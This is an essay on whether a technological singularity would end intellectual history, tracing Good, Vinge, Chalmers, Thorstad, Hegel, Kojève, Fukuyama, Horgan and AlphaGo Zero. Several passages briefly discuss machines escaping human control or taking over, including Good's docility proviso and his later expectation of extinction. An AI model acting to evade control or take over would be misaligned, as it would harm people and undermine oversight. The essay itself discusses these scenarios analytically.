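# Whether a technological singularity would end intellectual history, and the framing of AI as apocalypse

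## What is the technological singularity, and why is it described as an end?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and changes the world faster than people can foresee or control. The modern idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when a few mathematicians and statisticians began to ask what would happen if technology kept speeding up, or if machines learned to design better machines. Several of them described the result as the end of human affairs in their present form, of the need for human inventors, or of the human era. If they were right, intellectual history (the course of human thought over time) might end too, since minds far more capable than ours might have little use for what people had worked out. Critics have often replied that this sounds like religious prophecy.

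### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his late friend, who was a founder of game theory and a pioneer of electronic computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing some singularity in history past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. For instance, the function 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann, who knew a great deal of history, forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical technique for extending a function past its original region. The technique fails at a singularity, so von Neumann may have meant the metaphor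 precisely.

Ulam's account is weak support for the claims later writers based on it. He paraphrases von Neumann in one sentence, which describes how things appeared and doesn't mention intelligent machines. He adds that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and that this proved wrong. The sentence just before the famous one is more relevant to intellectual history. In it, von Neumann feared that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". He was describing a loss of interest in science rather than machines that do it better.

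Machines enter this history with I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime colleague of Alan Turing. In a 1959 report, Good wrote that a machine capable of designing a better one would set off an "explosion", after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be Utopia or extermination. Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) sketched a route to this point. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times more to reach that of a human baby, and then spend a little more to reach "the baby Newton". They would educate this last machine and ask it to design its successor. Science would then advance explosively, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. An editor of the volume added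 in brackets that people might keep an advantage in some very hard fields, because they draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

Good's best-known statement came in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
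2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any that people could design.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So people could stop inventing once they had built one: it would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good attached a proviso, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

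Good moves quickly from the third step to the fourth. The philosopher David Chalmers fills the gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He points out that if people designed the first such machine, and it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, then it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same holds for the next machine. This only shows what each machine *could* do, and Chalmers adds the condition that nothing stops them from doing it.

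Writers often drop the proviso in the last step, that the machine be docile. Chalmers quotes the passage with a full stop after "need ever make", where Good had a comma. The explosion in step four does not depend on docility, since a machine that nobody could control might improve itself just as fast. Docility matters only to whether people can safely stop inventing, and the quoted passage gives no method for securing it. The word "need" also matters, because Good was describing an end to the necessity of human invention, after which people could still invent things for pleasure. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

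Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the singularity its name and much of its drama. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes to it: computers might "wake up", large networks might wake up together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Because computer hardware had improved so steadily, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has four years left.

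Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why this would be an end. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because every trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be roughly as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals, especially if they also differed from human minds in kind. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had already met the difficulty of seeing past that point in their own work, as "an opaque wall across the future".

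Vinge's argument so far concerns forecasting, but his essay also describes a blunter kind of end. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be a human tool, any more than humans are tools of rabbits, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, describes humankind more mildly as passing "from center stage". Vinge thought that never reaching a singularity would also be an end. If hardware stopped improving and superhuman intelligence never emerged, people might enjoy a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress".

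### Three meanings of the word

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, complained about this in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) blog post and distinguished three ideas. He gave a modest and a strong version of each.

*Accelerating change* is the idea that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, the change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. This idea does not involve an end, because a quantity that keeps doubling every two years has no special point on its curve. Trades and customs may disappear as the pace rises, but that has been happening for centuries.

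The *event horizon* is Vinge's idea that smarter-than-human minds will make the future qualitatively stranger. In the strong version, the future becomes wholly unpredictable, because predicting what such a mind would do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, a person would have to play at its level. The horizon is a limit on foresight. People beyond it might flourish, die out or continue to debate Plato, and the horizon alone gives no reason to expect one of these over the others. The strong version also seems too strong, because someone who could not guess any of Deep Blue's moves could still have safely predicted that it would beat them.

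The *intelligence explosion* is Good's loop, in which intelligence improves whatever produces it. In the strong version, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits. This implies that humans would no longer be the best inventors on the planet. The claim that the human era would end needs further premises, chiefly that people would lose control of what happens next, and the claim that earlier human thought would lose its value needs different ones.

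Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions support one another, but the strong versions contradict one another. For example, extending Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, requires predicting what those machines will do, which the strong horizon claim rules out. The forecast also leaves out the speed-up those machines would bring as designers, which is the central idea of the explosion.

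The mathematical metaphor becomes literal in one version, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion combined with an intelligence explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and machines take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that this is physically impossible, and he uses the word "singularity" for Good's loop with or without the infinities. The loop could stop at a physical limit that is still far above the human level.

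### A definition, and a dispute about growth

Amnon Eden and colleagues collected essays for and against many of these claims in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad builds on their work and defines a singularity hypothesis by three components: a quantity, the claim that growth in this quantity will accelerate, and the claim that the accelerating growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version Thorstad examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines.

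At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty. Most advocates therefore take "accelerating" to mean something faster, often hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A simple case is a quantity proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the time and T the date of the singularity. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. World population has also looked hyperbolic. A well-known 1960 model closely fitted its growth with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and population has not followed that curve. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

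Only the third component involves an "end". Machine intelligence could grow at an accelerating rate for a while without any break in history, if it levelled off early or if people kept control of what it was used for. Most of the philosophical argument has still been about the growth.

Chalmers thinks the case for a singularity deserves to be taken seriously. He argues that there will be machines as intelligent as an average person, then machines more intelligent than any person, and then superintelligence, at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Each step is conditional on the absence of "defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. The last step also depends on his proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every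 generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, 73 generations multiply intelligence a thousandfold. Chalmers also considers the case in which the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 percent, so there is no intelligence explosion.

Thorstad expects the gains to shrink. In the working paper that preceded the article, he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first (Thorstad 2022). American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry poured in labour and capital while the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold. Machines would face the same diminishing returns. Thorstad also worries about bottlenecks.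 If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Chalmers had pointed to the large results that came from Turing's small advantage in design ability over an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make.

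Thorstad seems right that an explosion needs sustained growth and that one example cannot establish it. But his evidence comes from fields in which people did the research, and falling productivity per researcher need not slow a field down if the number and speed of researchers rise quickly enough. Bottlenecks would also affect some kinds of explosion more than others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs improvements in chip production as well, where new factories take a long time to build. Whether an explosion would occur depends on how much each generation of machines adds to the design of the next, and neither philosopher had a measurement of this.

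As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, singly or in large teams, using software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research there, so part of Good's loop already exists. More than a billion people use AI. Methods for aligning these systems with human intentions, and for monitoring them, remain imperfect, and nobody can assume the systems will have the docility Good required.

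None of this refutes Thorstad, who granted for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence and doubted only what would come after. But it has changed how people in the industry talk. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" and that the transition was part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. This is accelerating change in Yudkowsky's sense, which does not imply that anything will end.

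### Eschatology, apocalypse, millenarianism

Yudkowsky's post also listed, with some irritation, a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", which he blamed on careless readers. This is the notion that the singularity is just "geek religion". People who seriously compare the singularity to religion use three terms from religious studies that are easily confused.

An eschatology is a doctrine about how history or the world ends. One example is the Islamic teaching that God will raise the dead and judge them on the Last Day. An eschatology need not give a date, and many people who believe in one don't expect to see the end themselves.

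The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for "unveiling" and originally meant a revelation of how the present world ends and a new one begins. In the Book of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible, John of Patmos sees plagues, a final battle and a judgement, followed by a new heaven and a new earth. In common use the word now refers only to the destruction, so "AI apocalypse" usually means a catastrophe.

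Millenarianism is the belief that a total and imminent transformation will replace the present order with a perfect one. Followers of the American preacher William Miller, for example, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844 and cleanse the earth. Good and Vinge also expected a total change fairly soon, but neither promised that it would be good. In 1959 Good considered both Utopia and extermination possible, and Vinge wrote that the new era could be "pretty bad".

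## In what senses could intellectual history come to an end?

Writers who expect the singularity to be an end seldom say what would stop. Everyone might die, or people might live on while machines did the thinking that mattered, and these outcomes have little in common. Someone who says that intellectual history will end could mean at least five different things.

| Claim | What would have to be true |
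|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left to think. |
| Displacement | People survive, but they no longer originate the important new ideas. |
| Incomprehension | People survive, but even the best trained cannot follow the ideas that matter most, however much time and help they get. |
| Obsolescence | Earlier human work loses its use or value, for people and for machines. |
| Completion | Somebody has answered the great questions correctly, and only details remain. |

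Each claim also needs a scope and a duration. Chemistry could be complete while ethics was still largely unsettled. If nobody could understand the best physics for a century but people then caught up, intellectual history would only have been interrupted.

### How the claims come apart

Extinction would make displacement and incomprehension trivially true, since no humans would be left to have ideas or understand them. It would not bring obsolescence, because machines that outlived us might still study Aristotle. I. J. Good's 1965 paper opened by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, but he later came to expect extinction. In *The human era is ending*, the British philosopher John Gray (2023) quotes a 1998 note in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because competition between countries would stop people from preventing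 a takeover by machines. Good's prediction is a reason to fear for people, but it implies nothing about the worth of their ideas.

There is already an example of displacement without obsolescence, in which machines find the results but draw on earlier human work. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results produced by its machines. The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that people had given the machines both the problems and the history of human work on them.

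Ideas have long become obsolete without machines displacing human thinkers. Nobody now consults Aristotle's *Physics* to find out how bodies move, because other people, such as Galileo and Newton, made it useless for that purpose. Matthew Sheffield, the host of Flux's *Science was always threatened by human limits* (2026), contrasts the *Physics* with Aristotle's *Ethics* and *Politics*, which have lasted better.

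People can fall behind machines in a field and still understand what the machines do. Chess programs have played better than any human for about two decades, but grandmasters study their games and copy some of their ideas. The reverse happened in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised a proof that nobody could check by hand. It showed that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ, but a computer had to check nearly 2,000 cases. A larger example came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) gives the length of the formal proof, which a computer program can check step by step, as 17 million lines. Nobody is going to read all of it, but people can still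 understand both the question, which Bernhard Riemann asked in 1859, and the answer.

Completing a subject doesn't require machines either. Explorers and surveyors finished mapping the world's coastlines, and their maps remained valuable afterwards. Machines could also take over a subject without ever completing it, if they kept finding new questions in it.

"Important ideas" is the vaguest phrase in the table. The mathematician David Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) starts from his colleague Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not just theorems. A machine that proved every theorem first would displace mathematicians completely if theorems are the product, but if Thurston was right, it could still leave people with much of what mathematicians do.

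### Hegel, Kojève and Fukuyama

People announced ends of this kind long before computers existed. In the 1820s the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel told his students in Berlin that art, in its highest vocation, "is and remains for us a thing of the past". His *Lectures on Aesthetics* describes art, religion and philosophy as three ways of grasping the deepest truths, with art using things that people can see and hear. In Hegel's account, the Greeks could express their whole idea of the divine in a marble statue, but the Christian God is too inward and spiritual for that, and modern people also want reasons and concepts. Thought therefore replaced sculpture in this role.

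In Hegel's account, philosophy displaces art, a role that later writers give to machines. Hegel expected artists to go on working and perhaps to improve. He didn't consider old art obsolete, and thought people needed to study art more than ever now that it no longer satisfied them by itself. His argument depends on art having a single highest task. Readers who want something else from a novel have no reason to think that art ended, and the century after his lectures produced Dostoevsky and Cézanne. The American philosopher Arthur Danto nevertheless revived the thesis in 1984. Twenty years earlier, Andy Warhol had exhibited copies of supermarket cartons, and nobody could tell by looking why they were art and the originals were not. Danto concluded that art had turned into a philosophical question about itself, and that artists could now do anything, but art as a whole had no direction left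 in which to advance.

Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher, applied the idea to all of history in a seminar on Hegel in Paris from 1933 to 1939, published in 1947 as *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*. On his account, people want others to recognise their worth and will risk their lives for it. The winners become masters and the losers slaves. This satisfies nobody, because a master is recognised only by people he doesn't respect. Work and revolt slowly undo the arrangement, until a state recognises all its citizens as equals. Kojève thought the principle of this final state had arrived with the French Revolution and Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806, and that there was no new principle to fight for afterwards.

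Philosophy would then disappear too. Philosophers search for wisdom, and once people have stopped changing in any essential way and possess a true account of themselves, there is nothing left to search for. This is the clearest case of completion. Kojève first wrote that art, love and play could continue. He retracted this in a later note, arguing that creatures with nothing to strive for would put up buildings as birds build nests and give concerts as frogs do. He changed his mind again after visiting Japan, because he believed that the Japanese had lived for centuries without historical struggles and had stayed human through disciplines of pure form, such as the tea ceremony.

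Kojève's friend Leo Strauss, a political philosopher, objected that the final state would not satisfy everyone. Some people would revolt against a world that had no room for great deeds, and history would start again. Kojève's argument also requires Hegel's account to be true and complete, which few philosophers have accepted. Kojève acted as if he believed it. After the war he became an official in the French economics ministry and worked on trade negotiations until he died in 1968. Other people continued to do philosophy, including some who had attended his seminar, such as Raymond Aron.

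The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama brought Kojève's thesis to a much larger audience in *The End of History?* (1989). Following Hegel, he held that the contradictions that drive history exist first as ideas, in broad worldviews. He argued that fascism had lost its appeal after its defeat in 1945 and that communism was losing its believers. He saw no other ideology that claimed to be right for everyone, so he concluded that liberal democracy was the last stage in the development of political ideas. He still expected events to continue. In a passage quoted in Café Américain's *Was Fukuyama Right?*, he wrote that societies need not all become liberal, so long as they stopped claiming to represent "different and higher forms of human society".

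Fukuyama argued that thought had reached its end in one subject, politics. He went further when he predicted "a very sad time" with no art or philosophy, in which people would only look after the museum of human history. His argument doesn't support this prediction, because poetry and metaphysics have never depended on political questions being unsettled.

Fukuyama's new job in the State Department's policy planning office may have helped the essay get noticed, according to The New Yorker's *Francis Fukuyama Postpones the End of History* (2018). The timing also helped, as the Berlin Wall fell a few months later and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Since then critics have pointed to jihadist terrorism, the rise of China under one-party rule and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These count against the thesis only if they come with a doctrine that people elsewhere adopt as a better way to live.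 *Life at the End of History* defends Fukuyama, 35 years on, as more credible than his critics allow, but a weakness of his thesis is that so few events could refute it.

Fukuyama himself raised a more serious problem in *The National Interest* in 1999. He wrote that history could not end as long as natural science continued, because biotechnology might alter the human nature that liberal democracy suits. So even his political thesis depends on whether science can end.

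### Stent and Horgan on the end of science

Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that intellectual history would end because progress undermines itself. He argued that hard conditions produce what he called Faustian people, who want power over the world around them. Their success makes life secure, children who grow up in security have less of this drive, and eventually too few people care enough to continue. Stent saw the beats and hippies as the first sign of this change. He expected a society like his picture of Polynesia, in which most people would enjoy their leisure while a few remaining Faustians kept the economy running.

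He also thought there was less and less to find out. Richard Dickerson and Max Delbrück, two Caltech scientists who reviewed the book side by side, disagreed about how convincing it was. In Delbrück's summary, Stent held that chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left. Physics had no natural limit, but it was becoming too expensive, and physicists were less and less sure what they were trying to discover. Mathematics was endless too, because Kurt Gödel had proved that no workable list of axioms can settle every question about whole numbers, but evolution might not have equipped the human brain for future mathematics.

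Stent therefore made a completion claim about chemistry and biology and something close to an incomprehension claim about mathematics. The loss of drive fits none of the five claims, because people who have lost interest could still think if they chose to. It is closer to von Neumann's fear that entirely different things might occupy the human mind.

Dickerson replied that something similar had happened before, when people in the Middle East took up farming around 9000 BC. He imagined a scholar of hunting who sees his neighbours penning animals and sowing seed, and concludes that the will to hunt is dying and idleness will follow. A few farmers may well have been idle in their spare time, but the surplus food also fed full-time craftsmen, and cities and writing came later. The scholar could not have foreseen any of this, and Dickerson thought Stent was in the same position. He also complained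 that Stent was inconsistent in saying that chemistry and biology were at a dead end because their subject matter was finite, and that physics was at a dead end because its subject matter was infinite.

Dickerson was mostly right. Hippies did not come to dominate society, and biologists went on to learn how to cut, read and edit DNA. In Web of Stories' *Scientific progress*, one molecular biologist recalls that by about 1961 the field's problems seemed solved in outline, with only routine work left, but that this work then led to important problems nobody had seen. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* (1998), Stent himself moved to neurobiology in mid-career and worked out how nerves control swimming and heartbeat in the leech. His warning about the cost of physics has held up better. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a giant particle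 accelerator in Texas because it had become too expensive.

Vernor Vinge compared the golden age he expected without a singularity to Stent's, with a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He noted that Stent, on page 137, names the development of transhuman intelligence as enough to break his forecast. This exception fits Stent's argument, because his reasons for expecting an end are mostly facts about people. Machines need not lose their drive when life gets comfortable, and evolution did not design their brains. The best future Vinge could imagine had both a golden age and progress, which he called "leaping Stent's barrier".

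The American science journalist John Horgan made a case that depends less on human character in *The End of Science* (1996) and again in *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997). Scientists have drawn a map of reality from quarks to galaxies, and written a history of the universe from the big bang to *Homo sapiens*. Horgan thinks both are essentially true, so nobody will overturn them, and later scientists can only fill in details or apply what they know. That leaves very ambitious researchers with what he calls ironic science, speculation that may be fascinating but nobody can test. His main example is string theory, which describes objects so small that a machine to detect them would have to be 1,000 light years around. He was writing about pure science and allowed that applied science had much further to go.

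Horgan says that nine in ten people respond to his forecast by saying that physicists thought the same a hundred years ago. He answers that they didn't, since they were still arguing about whether atoms existed. He adds that a few centuries of rapid progress give no assurance that it will last. That seems right, though such a short record can't show that the end is near either. He also admits that he should have defined a "fundamental" discovery, and proposes that a theory is fundamental in proportion to how widely it applies in space and time. This definition makes his forecast hard to refute. A theory of consciousness could change how everyone thinks about themselves and still count as minor, because it would apply only to some creatures on one planet.

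Some later events support Horgan. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku 1,000 dollars that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics by 2020, and he won. But in 1998 astronomers had discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which few of them expected. In *My Doubts about The End of Science* (2023), Horgan wrote that he had studied the mathematics of quantum mechanics and found that experts cannot agree on what the theory implies about matter, space or time. He had once called the theory a firm foundation, but now it reminded him of a house of cards. This is a better objection than the one about the nineteenth century, because it challenges his premise that the map is true. He still declined to retract *The End of Science* when Flux asked him in May 2026.

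The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, names Horgan among the people who thought science was in decline, and argues that AI removes two constraints on science. Companies can add researchers by building data centres, and these researchers don't need decades of training to reach the frontier of a field. But this mostly answers the complaint that discoveries take more resources than they used to. If the map is already complete, extra researchers will only fill in the details faster.

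Horgan had considered machine scientists in the last chapter of his book, where he predicted that even a godlike computer at the end of time would never learn why there is something rather than nothing. Greater intelligence would not overcome all the limits he had in mind. A better mind might understand consciousness where people had failed, but it would still have only one universe to observe, and Horgan argued that nobody can work out how probable our universe was from a single case.

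### Harari, Kissinger and the machines

Recent writers on AI have mostly predicted displacement. The biology blog Sandwalk (2026) quotes Nick Bostrom telling *Nature* that there is "a good likelihood" that superintelligent AI will do all scientific research by 2050, though a few people might continue it as a hobby without contributing anything useful. The blogger finds this ridiculous and doubts that an AI could collect fossils in Greenland. That is a fair point about physical work, but machines would still displace people in the sense that matters here if they decided where to dig and what the bones meant, even if people always did the digging. By contrast, Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer argue in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026) that scientists have more to do than ever.

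The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar claim about culture as a whole. Fortune (2023) reports that he told a London audience in September 2023 that AI could bring "the end of human history", by which he meant the end of the period dominated by human beings. He called AI the first tool that can make decisions by itself, and thought it very likely to "eat up all of human culture" within a few years and start producing a new one. In an essay for *The Economist* that April, he had suggested that cults might one day revere texts that no human wrote (excerpted in Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*).

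The word "dominated" makes this a displacement claim, because people would still be alive and history would go on with something else in charge. Harari thought AI could also threaten the survival of civilisation, and he argued in *AI and the Future of Humanity* that it would need neither consciousness nor robot bodies to do so. But his statement about history doesn't depend on anyone dying. It isn't an obsolescence claim either, since everything people have made since the Stone Age would still be used at least once, as input to the machine. His forecast was too fast. More than three years later, AI produces a great deal of text, music and mathematics, but it has not replaced human culture.

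In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, worried about AI's effect on human understanding. He argued that the printing press had created an Age of Reason by allowing the search for empirical knowledge to replace religious doctrine, and that AI was now upsetting that order. He asked what would happen to history if machines acquired knowledge by processes of their own and used it for purposes that fit no human category. AI systems, he wrote, are "mathematical interpretations of observed data" and do not explain the reality behind the data. He thought the world would become both more transparent and "increasingly mysterious."

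This is an incomprehension claim. People would have more correct answers but fewer explanations, whereas Enlightenment thinkers had promised more of both. Kissinger did not think human thought was finished, and the philosopher Yuk Hui, in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), reads him as calling for a new philosophy to respond to the change.

Kissinger's best-known comparison is weaker than the rest of his essay. In a passage from The Atlantic, extracted on a blog, he wondered whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. The Incas suffered conquest and epidemics, which were much worse than incomprehension, and the incomprehension did not last. Garcilaso de la Vega, the son of an Inca noblewoman and a Spanish captain, grew up speaking both languages and in 1609 published a history of the Incas in Spanish. Europeans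 were unfamiliar to the Incas but had the same kind of mind, whereas Kissinger's fear requires a gap that learning could not close.

None of these writers argues that the works of Plato or Darwin would become worthless. Gray comes closest when he writes that conscious machines far more intelligent than people would leave humans as obsolescent as "sundials and quill pens". But his claim is about people, and a book can still be useful when its author no longer is.

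## Would superhuman machines have any use for earlier human thought?

Sundials and quill pens fell out of use because something better replaced them. The argument that human thought will fall out of use for the same reason is short, but writers seldom set it out in full.

1. Machines will find better answers to every question that people have asked.
2. A worse answer has no use once a better one exists.
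3. So earlier human work will have no use.

The argument has a gap because its premises are only about answers, while its conclusion is about all human work. Someone could accept both premises and still think Anne Frank's diary is worth keeping, since it doesn't seem to be an answer to anything. A defender could reply that the diary answers the question of what it was like to hide from the Nazis in Amsterdam. That closes the gap but makes the first premise much harder to believe, because it is hard to see how a machine could answer that question better than she did.

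Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, comes close to the first premise in an essay for Compact. He thinks machines may soon surpass people in every kind of thinking. He accuses the AI companies of planning a world in which human skill and effort "will have been rendered irrelevant", and he wants to stop them. He describes giving the AI model Claude some primary sources and a hint about an article he planned to write. Within minutes it reached conclusions close to his own, which he found "phenomenally deflating".

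Conti's experience is good evidence that machines can displace scholars, but not that earlier human thought is obsolete, because Claude was working from old documents and would have had nothing to interpret without them. Conti himself rejects the second premise, arguing that people wanted poets as well as poetry.

The second premise also fails in some ordinary cases. Einstein's mechanics is more accurate than Newton's, but engineers still design bridges with Newton's because the calculations are easier and the error is too small to matter. A machine that could easily do the harder calculations would have less reason to use Newton's. Wrong answers can also be useful for teaching. In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen advises people who write for language models to record their dead ends and explain why a plausible wrong answer is wrong.

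A defender of the argument could accept these exceptions and still expect most human work to stop being useful. Something like this has already happened in one field.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. People have played it for thousands of years and have passed on what they learned in proverbs, books and standard corner sequences called joseki. To build AlphaGo, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind first trained a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to predict the moves of experts in human games. It then improved the program by having it play against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

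Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without any human games. Its training repeated this cycle:

1. A neural network, which starts with random settings, takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.
2. The program uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations before each move. This search usually picks much stronger moves than the network would pick alone.
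3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game and works out the winner from the rules.
4. It adjusts the network so that the probabilities move closer to the choices the search made, and the estimate moves closer to the actual result.
5. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle begins again.

No step needs a human example, because the search supplies better moves to imitate and the rules supply the verdict.

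After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This score exaggerates the effect of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two changes in its design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning three games in four. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it used the same learning method and network design, but DeepMind had started it on human games and given it some hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games, beat it by 89 games to 11. The match can't separate the effect of the human games from that of the features, but AlphaGo Zero won without either.

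AlphaGo Zero did not need the human record of Go to become the best player of the game. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". It rediscovered several joseki (standard corner sequences) by itself, and later replaced a common one with a previously unknown variation. It was slow to grasp ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

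Another result from the same research supports the view that superhuman machines would have a use for earlier human thought. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, of the same design, to predict expert moves from human games. AlphaGo Zero was beating this network within a day, but the network remained better at predicting what human professionals would play. The human records were a better source for learning how people play than millions of games of self-play.

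Silver, Hubert and colleagues soon extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). DeepMind (2018) reported that the resulting program, AlphaZero, convincingly beat the strongest hand-crafted programs for both games.

Learning by self-play works in games like Go because a program can practise very quickly and a short piece of code can determine the winner. A person who played ten games of Go a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. The program also started with the complete rules, including the legal moves in each position and how to score the final board. Those rules are a product of earlier human thought. No amount of self-play would have shown that people enjoy Go rather than some other game played with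 stones.

Formal mathematics, like a game, has fixed rules and an automatic check. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more, so the human proofs made up about a tenth of one percent of the total. Machines still reuse and repair old human proofs.

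### Where there is no referee

Nobody can write a program that decides whether a constitution is just or a biography is fair, and a doctor cannot try a million treatments on one patient. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, admit that self-taught programs did not progress from closed problems with exact scores to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Language models can handle a much wider range of tasks because they were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains examples of nearly everything people do with words.

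Silver and Sutton think this dependence will pass. They argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that a machine that learns from the approval of human judges can't discover a strategy the judges fail to appreciate. They want machines to learn from measurable consequences such as heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. A machine that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago, they add, might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Either machine would have needed experiments to get further.

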